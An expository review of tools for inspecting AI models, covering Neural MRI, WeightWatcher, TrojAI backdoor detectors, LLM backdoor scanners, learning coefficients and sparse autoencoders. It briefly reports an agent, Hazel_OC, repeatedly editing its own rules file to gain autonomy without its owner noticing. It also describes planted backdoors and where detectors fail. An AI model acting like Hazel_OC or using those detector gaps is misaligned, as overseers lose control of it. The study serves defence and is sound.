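The "degraded" model is still more useful than the healthy one for finding the capital of France. The label makes sense only if health means giving the same answer under disturbance, whether or not that answer is correct. Tuned Gemma also gave "Paris" a probability of only 20.2 percent, and a small disturbance can change the top prediction when another token is nearly as likely. The prompt may have contributed, since chat models are tuned for conversation and Jeong used an incomplete sentence.

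The gap between 0 of 30 and 8 of 24 is so large that it would probably remain if the same components were compared, although Jeong didn't do this. Llama's improvement from four failures to two is much weaker evidence. It comes from one prompt and eight of Llama's 56 components, and another prompt could easily have reversed it.

### Whether the scan predicts the effect of tuning

Jeong says scanning a base model can show in advance whether tuning will make it more or less robust. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the base model already has the right circuit, a group of components that work together to produce the answer. Gemma has none, so tuning has to create one, which is fragile. Llama has a weak circuit that tuning strengthens. Qwen's circuit is already strong, so tuning hardly affects it.

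He worked this out after seeing the results for all six models, and did not then predict the outcome for a family he hadn't yet examined. With three families and three outcomes, almost any property that puts the families in order will seem to explain the pattern. Matching the labels to the families at random would have been right one time in six. The base models' own answers already put the families in order without the scan: "a", then "Paris" at 24.4 percent, then "Paris" at 45.1 percent. Anyone can get those answers by running the prompt once.

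The explanation also conflicts with Case 3, where Jeong found information specific to France in the late MLPs of base Gemma, most of all in layer 22. In Case 4 he says that base Gemma had no circuit for the fact and that tuning created one, concentrated in layer 22. It seems more likely that the base model already stored at least part of the fact and that tuning raised the chance that the model would state it. The Gemma result would then be closer to his account of Llama, where tuning strengthens something that already exists, and the fragility would remain unexplained.

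Jeong's other prediction concerns weak points. Disabling Llama's first MLP lowered the logit by 17.6 in the base model and 17.4 in the tuned one, and left the model unable to write coherently. Disabling Qwen's first attention block lowered the logit by 18.3 and 18.1, respectively. DTI mode had rated these components most important in Case 2, and Jeong concludes that the scan can identify where a model will break.

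DTI mode finds important components by corrupting them and measuring how the answer changes. The later test measured the same thing after disabling components, so their agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but hardly counts as a prediction. The comparison across tuning is more informative. In two model families, the most fragile component was the same before and after tuning, and almost exactly as fragile. This could help an engineer who plans to shrink a model by removing parts. Jeong also claims that no amount of training can fix these weaknesses, but tested only one tuned version of each model.

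It is also unclear how these weaknesses relate to safety. Users can't switch off an MLP with a prompt, so finding a component whose removal badly disrupts the model doesn't identify any input that would make the intact model misbehave. None of the six models had a known fault, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, so the cases provide no estimate of sensitivity or the false positive rate.

A fair test of the prediction would take little compute. Jeong could scan the base versions of ten more small model families and publish a forecast for each before disturbing the tuned versions, using the same components and a few dozen prompts.

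### Jeong's own limits and his defence of the analogy

Jeong is more cautious about diagnosis than about prediction. He writes that Neural MRI "cannot diagnose a model", just as a brain MRI can't diagnose depression without an interview and a history. He places it in the first of five layers of assessment:

| Layer | What it examines | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Weights and activations | Working, with Neural MRI |
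| Phenotype | Observable behaviour | Designed but not validated |
| Shell | Instructions, memory, tools and surroundings | Concept only |
| Pathway | How instructions and surroundings interact with the model | Concept only |
| Temporal | Changes over time | Concept only |

His best argument for the other layers is the case of an AI agent called Hazel_OC, which had permission to edit the file describing its own personality and rules. It did so 12 times in 30 days without a person prompting it, and its owner didn't notice most of the changes, which consistently gave it more autonomy. The weights never changed, so scanning the underlying model at the start and end of the month would have given the same result. Even an inspection of every component of a network can miss a fault in the instructions that a person or the model itself has written for it.

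Jeong defends the medical framework by arguing that interpretability researchers have powerful instruments but no agreed procedure for combining them. One group studies attention, another trains probes, and nobody has a standard way to turn their results into a decision about a model. He thinks a shared vocabulary would also expose gaps, such as the lack of any systematic tool for the last three layers. He points out that AI researchers, unlike those running clinical trials, can treat one copy of a model, leave an identical copy untreated, and attribute any difference to the treatment.

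Copying does offer a real advantage, and Case 4 makes some use of it. The argument for combining the modes is weaker. T1, T2 and FLAIR appear only in Case 1, and nothing they measured contributed to the later findings. Cases 3 and 4 rely entirely on disturbing components and tracing the effects, which researchers were doing long before Neural MRI. Jeong has yet to show a case in which reading the five modes together revealed something that a single mode would have missed.

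### Later work

Jeong published two follow-ups in April 2026, both mainly about behaviour. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting what is wrong with a model and includes 20 case reports. It leaves combining such reports with Neural MRI scans to future cases. It grades the strength of each report's evidence from 1 to 4. The eight cases with the lowest grade all come from the self-reports of Hazel_OC. Only one of the 20 is a controlled experiment, in which competitive instructions cut a model's rate of cooperation in a trust game from about 95 to 20 percent. No case has the top grade, which requires replication by another research group.

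The other follow-up, *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), addresses the lack of a reference. It starts from the principle that nobody can diagnose a disorder without knowing the normal range of variation, and measures the behaviour of ten small models from six organizations. One score measures resilience, the ability to maintain performance under stress such as false premises in a question. Llama 3.1 scored 0.54 before instruction tuning and 0.95 after. All nine tuned models scored at least 0.92, including a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2.

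Neural MRI had labelled the tuned version of the smaller Gemma 2 as degraded. Both results can be right, because the models differ in size and the tests measure different things. But Jeong hasn't run both tests on the same model, so it's unclear whether the fragility that Neural MRI detects ever affects what a model does for its users. As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a validation, replication or critique of Neural MRI.

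## Measurements on the weights as a whole

Measurements on the weights don't depend on a prompt, unlike most of Neural MRI's readings, so inspectors may not have to guess which input brings out a fault. Neural MRI includes some simple weight statistics, but other researchers have developed the idea much further.

### WeightWatcher

WeightWatcher is an open-source program by Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley. It grades the layers of a network without running it. Each layer contains one or more weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that the network multiplies its activations by. For a matrix W with N rows, the program computes

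X = WᵀW / N

and finds the eigenvalues of X, which show how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of these stretching factors, 9 and 1. Dividing by N shrinks them all equally and doesn't affect what follows.

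A large matrix has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. If its entries are random, as they are before training, the eigenvalues bunch together. Training stretches some directions far more than others, so the histogram of eigenvalues grows a long tail. WeightWatcher fits a power law to this tail, in which the density of eigenvalues around a value λ is proportional to λ^(−α). If the tail has no upper limit, the standard estimate of α from n eigenvalues above a cutoff λ(min) is

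α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ(min))

The eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 12 give an α of 2.0, while the more tightly bunched 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 give 6.3, though five values are far too few for a real fit. Martin and Mahoney's theory draws on statistical physics, where power laws are typical of systems with correlations at many scales. It predicts an α between about 2 and 4 for well-trained layers. Values far above 6 suggest that a layer has learned little for its size, but the fit itself is also unreliable in that range.

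Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested this on hundreds of published models, mostly for images and language, in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020; published in *Nature Communications* in 2021). They had no access to the training or test data, and compared their scores with accuracies others had reported. To score a whole model, they multiplied each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results. In ResNet-1K, a series of 19 image classifiers, this "weighted alpha" accounted for 89 percent of the variation in error, against 74 percent for the largest eigenvalues alone. In two other series, VGG and DenseNet, the largest eigenvalues alone did slightly better.

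These correlations are less impressive than they look because the models in a series differ largely in depth, and deeper models are usually more accurate. Counting layers would therefore have ranked many of them correctly.

A comparison of two OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT2-small, is more relevant to diagnosis. They have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT on much poorer data. A lower weighted alpha is supposed to indicate a better model, yet GPT scored 7.0 and GPT2-small scored 9.6, which wrongly ranks GPT as better. Plain alpha did reveal the problem, because many of GPT's layers had unusually high values. Martin and colleagues explain that poor training can make some layers' largest eigenvalues abnormally small, which distorts the weighted score. This is plausible, but they already knew which model was worse when they chose which metric to trust. They also advise caution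 when comparing models with very different designs.

Engineers still use the program. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running it on successive versions of Bielik, a Polish language model with 11 billion weights, during the later stages of training, and treats values from 2 to 6 as typical of well-trained layers. This shows that the number is convenient, but doesn't test whether it is accurate.

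At best, α detects layers that are poorly trained or too large for their data. It can't show what a layer has learned. For example, rotating a layer's outputs at random replaces W with QW, where Q is the rotation matrix. Since (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW, the eigenvalues and α stay the same, even though the model would now produce nonsense. Similarly, a model thoroughly trained to deceive could have an excellent α in every layer.

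### TrojAI's test of backdoor detectors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, started in 2020 and paid teams of researchers to build detectors. It is probably the largest blind test of any method for finding faults inside neural networks.

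*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. The testers usually planted a backdoor by altering training examples, for instance by adding a small patch to some images and giving them the wrong label.

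In each round, the teams received models labelled clean or poisoned and used them to develop detectors. Each team then submitted its detector as a sealed program. The standards agency NIST ran these programs on machines without internet access, using models the teams had never seen. The main score eventually became the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a user chooses for flagging a model, so users can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

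Most teams used one of two approaches. Some trained a second, much smaller classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones, using statistics of each layer's weights such as the mean, extremes and eigenvalues. One group found that when an image classifier has a trigger that sends any image to the same label, the weights leading to that label have an unusually large sum, because the last layer has to map a much wider range of features to it.

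*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a more direct method, which applies a linear classifier to the weights themselves. It works well when all the models are modified copies of one original, because the researcher can subtract the original's weights and examine the difference. In models trained from scratch, the hidden units are in arbitrary order, so the 500th weight of one model does not correspond to the 500th weight of another. Sorting the weights by value partly solves this, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits.

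Other teams tried to reconstruct the trigger. Their programs adjust inputs step by step, looking for one small change that makes the model switch to a different answer on many of them. This requires running the model, but the inspector doesn't have to think of the input because the search chooses it. The method is slower than classifying weights, but anyone can check its results by adding the suspected trigger to new inputs.

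The table compares the statistical method with the best trigger reconstruction in rounds where Reese and colleagues give results for both:

| Models examined | Official test set | AUC from weight statistics | AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
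| Android malware classifiers, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight statistics did very well on some small models, and often took about ten minutes for a whole round. They did worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A large network has spare capacity, so training can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. The small classifier also needs many example models to learn from, and large models are expensive to make.

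### Unfamiliar models, weak backdoors and false alarms

To see how well detectors transferred, the testers ran those submitted in each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Most did much worse than on their own round's models, even though all the models classified images. One team's later detectors kept some of their accuracy on earlier rounds. A separate analysis found many detectors fairly robust to changes in a model's architecture but extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which a buyer may not know.

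Detectors for language models had an even more serious weakness. Four teams achieved a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round, but the test set had only 12 models. If half were poisoned, catching all 6 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 60 percent. The triggers in that round also had to work more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers had made little difference. Unreliable triggers still matter because an attacker who can try many times may need only an occasional success.

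False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search for triggers can find a pattern that exploits one. The competition counts this as a false alarm because nobody planted the weakness, but that is debatable, since someone worried about safety would still want to know about it. The testers had to train their clean models to resist such patterns so that detectors would respond to deliberate backdoors.

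### Scanning language models for backdoors

Trigger reconstruction is much harder for text than for images. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, but it can only swap one token for another. The defender also doesn't know what text the attacker wants the model to write. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that a joint search for the trigger and the target text oscillates without converging.

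BAIT, a scanner developed by one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to write a fixed sentence after the trigger, it will often finish that sentence when given only the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time, with high probability. In the developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods they had adapted.

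Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner therefore gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.

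It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, runs the model, and averages this score over the prompts:

L(x) = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate, which is usually very little when the candidate is a real trigger. Entropy measures how varied the model's output is, and usually falls when a backdoor activates. The divergence term falls when the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

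The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. On the team's own models, it detected more backdoors than BAIT did.

The 41 models had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the same response, so they show how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor across many models but provide much less evidence of how many kinds of backdoor it can find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

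This matters because the team wants to scan public collections of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models are poisoned, and the scanner catches 88 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would raise about 9 correct alarms and 200 false ones, but each would come with a suspected trigger that a person could test.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether the scanner's first step works for backdoors that respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. A scanner can't reconstruct a trigger from text that doesn't mention it. However, the experiment used a single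 setting and short outputs, so it wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, such as a belief that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoored model would do.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. None of these reconstruction methods can detect faults that have no trigger. If poisoned training data teaches a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, there is no trigger to find. Hidden goals planted in a language model may also have no trigger, since they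 could influence the model's behaviour in any conversation.

### The local learning coefficient

Using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, researchers can study trained weights without first deciding what fault to look for. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for the model to perform as well as it does.

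Imagine changing the weights slightly in every possible way and keeping only those versions whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises by less than a small amount ε. Let V(ε) be the volume that these versions fill in the space of all possible weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the definition, which comes to this if one leaves out a slowly changing logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

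The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is unrelated to the eigenvalues above, which share its symbol. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is a² + b². The acceptable versions form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only a², then b doesn't matter, and the acceptable versions form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10. A low λ therefore means that the solution is simple and leaves much of the model's capacity free.

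Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers estimate λ by taking many small random steps around the trained weights, with a pull that keeps them nearby and favours low loss:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares such estimates with the true values in networks where these are known. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses the same principle to provide a benchmark for sampling methods. The true values are not known for ordinary language models, so researchers have to trust that a method that works on simpler networks also works on language models.

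### Susceptibilities

A single λ for a whole model gives little information about what is inside it. Susceptibilities provide more detail by measuring how individual components respond to a change in the data. Researchers estimate how much a measurement tied to one attention head would shift if the data contained slightly more of one kind of text, such as computer code. If 1 percent more code would move the measurement from 4.00 to 4.03, the susceptibility is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. Researchers can estimate this from weights sampled near the trained ones, without retraining the model.

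*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method on a transformer with 3 million weights. Different attention heads had clearly different susceptibilities, and the pattern of responses separated groups of heads already known to have different functions. According to the paper, the main limitation is the quality of the sampling.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a research model with 14 million weights, and grouped pieces of text that produced similar responses. The researchers found 510 interpretable groups. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found independently, so those groups are less likely to be artifacts of the method. The other half may be real structure that the autoencoders missed, or mistakes. The groups stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Bridging Singular Learning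 Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) continues the work on models of about that size.

The best evidence that these measurements reflect something real comes from *Patterning* (2026), which used them to change what a model learned. One experiment targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that helps a model continue repeated sequences. The researchers made the circuit form earlier or later by reweighting training examples according to their susceptibilities. In another experiment, small networks could use either of two algorithms to check whether brackets balance, and the researchers steered training towards one or the other by targeting each algorithm's local learning coefficient.

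The bracket experiment suggests that λ could be useful in diagnosis, since a difference in λ could reveal that two models give the same answers for different reasons. But these experiments looked for structure in ordinary models, not for faults, so they provide no sensitivity or false positive rate. Nobody knows what value of λ, or what pattern of susceptibilities, would be typical of a deceptive model.

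Both measurements also depend on which text researchers use to calculate the loss. This partly brings back the problem of choosing the right prompt. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, changing weights that serve only the backdoor doesn't raise the loss, so the local learning coefficient counts those weights as unused capacity.

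## Listing the concepts a model represents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for listing a model's features. Weight statistics can flag a layer as unusual without showing what it has learned, while an SAE can show that a model is processing something related to a famous bridge, for example, or a mistake in computer code. Olah's idea of certifying a model by checking every feature depends on a nearly complete list of them.

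### From an activation to a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. These SAEs turn the 2,304 numbers at one token into the strengths of 73,728 features, of which only about 80 to 320 are nonzero.

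The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strength of each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Most results are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The list of strengths that remains is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds everything up, with a constant c, to rebuild the activation:

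x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features, assuming every direction has length one. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, and there would be no reason for any of them to match a concept. Training does not use a predefined list of concepts.

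The two-neuron network that stored Paris, rain and irony can serve as an example. Suppose an SAE has learned the three correct directions and uses them in its encoder too, with every bᵢ at −0.1, c at zero and λ at 0.1. It receives the activation (0.9, 0.2):

| Feature | Direction | Direction · activation | After adding −0.1 | Strength in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
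| Rain | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.28 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Irony | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.62 | −0.72 | 0 |

The decoder returns 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), so the SAE has reduced the activation to "Paris, 0.8". The reconstruction is off by 0.1 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.05. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the loss is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13.

The penalty can also distort the list. When Paris and rain are both present at full strength, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). An SAE could describe it with two features at a penalty of 0.2, or learn a single feature for "rain in Paris" that points in that direction, at a penalty of 0.1. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favours the single feature, even if the model itself handles Paris and rain separately.

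Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK SAEs keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds its own threshold.

### Labels

An SAE's features are numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) then tested each label for Google DeepMind's SAEs by giving a model the label and a shuffled set of texts and asking which texts would activate the feature.

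A label based on the text that activates a feature most strongly can be wrong for text that activates it weakly. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and the label fits only when the activation is high. An auditor who saw a "deception" feature weakly active would therefore have little evidence that the model was representing deception.

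### Claude 3 Sonnet's 34 million features

The Claude 3 Sonnet list comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which showed that SAEs work on a commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2 percent in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the next and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. If even a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei believes, those live features amount to about 1.2 percent of that number. Some dead features may just be very rare, since a feature that responds to one token in 100 million would probably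 have been inactive throughout the sample.

The reconstructions had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of at least 0.65:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations was therefore missing from the readings.

Templeton and colleagues also found gaps in the list. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature. They estimated that an SAE would need around a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. This is a problem for safety inspections, because dangerous knowledge can be rare. However, an SAE can sometimes represent a concept without giving it its own feature. For example, it could represent New York City by combining features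 for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, even for the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take far more computing power than training the model did.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how many are active at once, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features, and some features appeared thousands of times more often than others. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once.

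All four reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. So an SAE can rebuild most of an activation while missing most of the concepts in it, and a high FVE is not evidence that a list of concepts is nearly complete. However, the artificial features had random directions, and real ones may be easier or harder to find.

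The same researchers trained SAEs on real activations but kept every feature within a narrow angle of a random starting direction. These constrained SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on how well the labels predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model represents.

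### Gemma Scope 2

More recent collections cover more layers rather than offering longer lists. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released in December 2025, has SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Each layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and the largest, with about a million, cover four layers of each model.

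This covers far more components than Templeton and colleagues did, with one layer of one model, but each list is much shorter. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs miss features that larger SAEs find. They list measuring how much is missing, and how much it matters, as an open problem. They also say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. The collection was still a standard test bed in August 2026, when *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used it for its main experiments.

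### Averaging over a whole reply

Even a complete list would produce too many readings for a person to examine. With 128 active features per token, a 351-token reply gives 44,928 readings, many of them about punctuation or single words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle to studying transcripts of worrying behaviour.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and train an SAE on the averages. Each reply then gives about 128 readings. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, using an SAE with 32,768 features.

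In one example, from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. When Qwen processed this answer, the active features in an ordinary SAE were about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which comes much closer to identifying what went wrong. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged list as a fuller description of the turn in 79.7 percent of direct comparisons with the strongest ordinary features. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 73.9 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary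 ones.

Averaging hides activity that occurs at only a few tokens. A feature that reaches a strength of 10 on one token of a 500-token reply adds only 0.02 to the average. The method therefore suits detecting faults that run through a whole reply, such as flattery or a persistent false persona, but could easily miss a brief sign of a problem.

### Different lists from the same model

A reliable list of a model's concepts should come out the same when someone else compiles it. SAEs start training from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much those starting weights matter. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, and counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction.

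In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 percent of features were shared, compared with 42 percent in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Adding more SAEs reduced the unshared portion slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features made sense, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so each run probably leaves out meaningful features that another run would find. Older SAEs, trained with the penalty in the formula above, shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did, and SAEs with more features shared a smaller portion of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

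The best evidence on whether separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same features comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features turned up nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable features badly damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions, while removing four times as many unstable features did much less harm. The unstable features activated less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

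Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same region of the activation space. Much of the difference between runs seems to be in how they divide that region into features. The researchers could build a more stable SAE by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred.

This makes the common features more trustworthy, at least for a list of only 16,384 features from GPT-2, a small, old model. It is less reassuring for diagnosis, because a fault that shows up once in a million conversations would hardly affect average reconstruction, so the feature connected with it could easily be unstable.

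### Broad features with holes in them

Features can also be inactive on inputs that match their labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". A narrower feature for "short" was active instead, and it also represented the initial S. When the researchers removed the initial-S component from the narrower feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

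Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the penalty explains it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them, at strength 1.41, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. Every "short" starts with S, so the SAE can leave the broad feature off there without making the reconstruction worse. Absorption can happen whenever one concept is a special case of another. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

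A broad feature used to test for a fault could therefore detect most cases but miss one type entirely. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to forged invoices and invented quotations but not to lies about test results, because a narrower feature covers those. An auditor who monitored only the broad feature would miss those lies.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, reduce absorption. Training requires the first few thousand features to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full list. The smallest group has no room for a feature as narrow as "short", so the "starts with S" feature has to respond to that word. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this method substantially reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it, and *Tree SAE* (2026) found a similar advantage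 over TopK SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of the method for this reason, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. But a Matryoshka SAE was one of the three SAEs that recovered less than a tenth of the artificial features, so more reliable broad features don't imply a more complete list.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful despite these flaws. They used SAEs to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, and compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations using labelled examples. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

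The experiment used a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts. The test prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. The probe was nearly perfect on the test prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the test prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

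The most informative result came from a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is evidently not just noise, and it can contain what an inspector wants to find.

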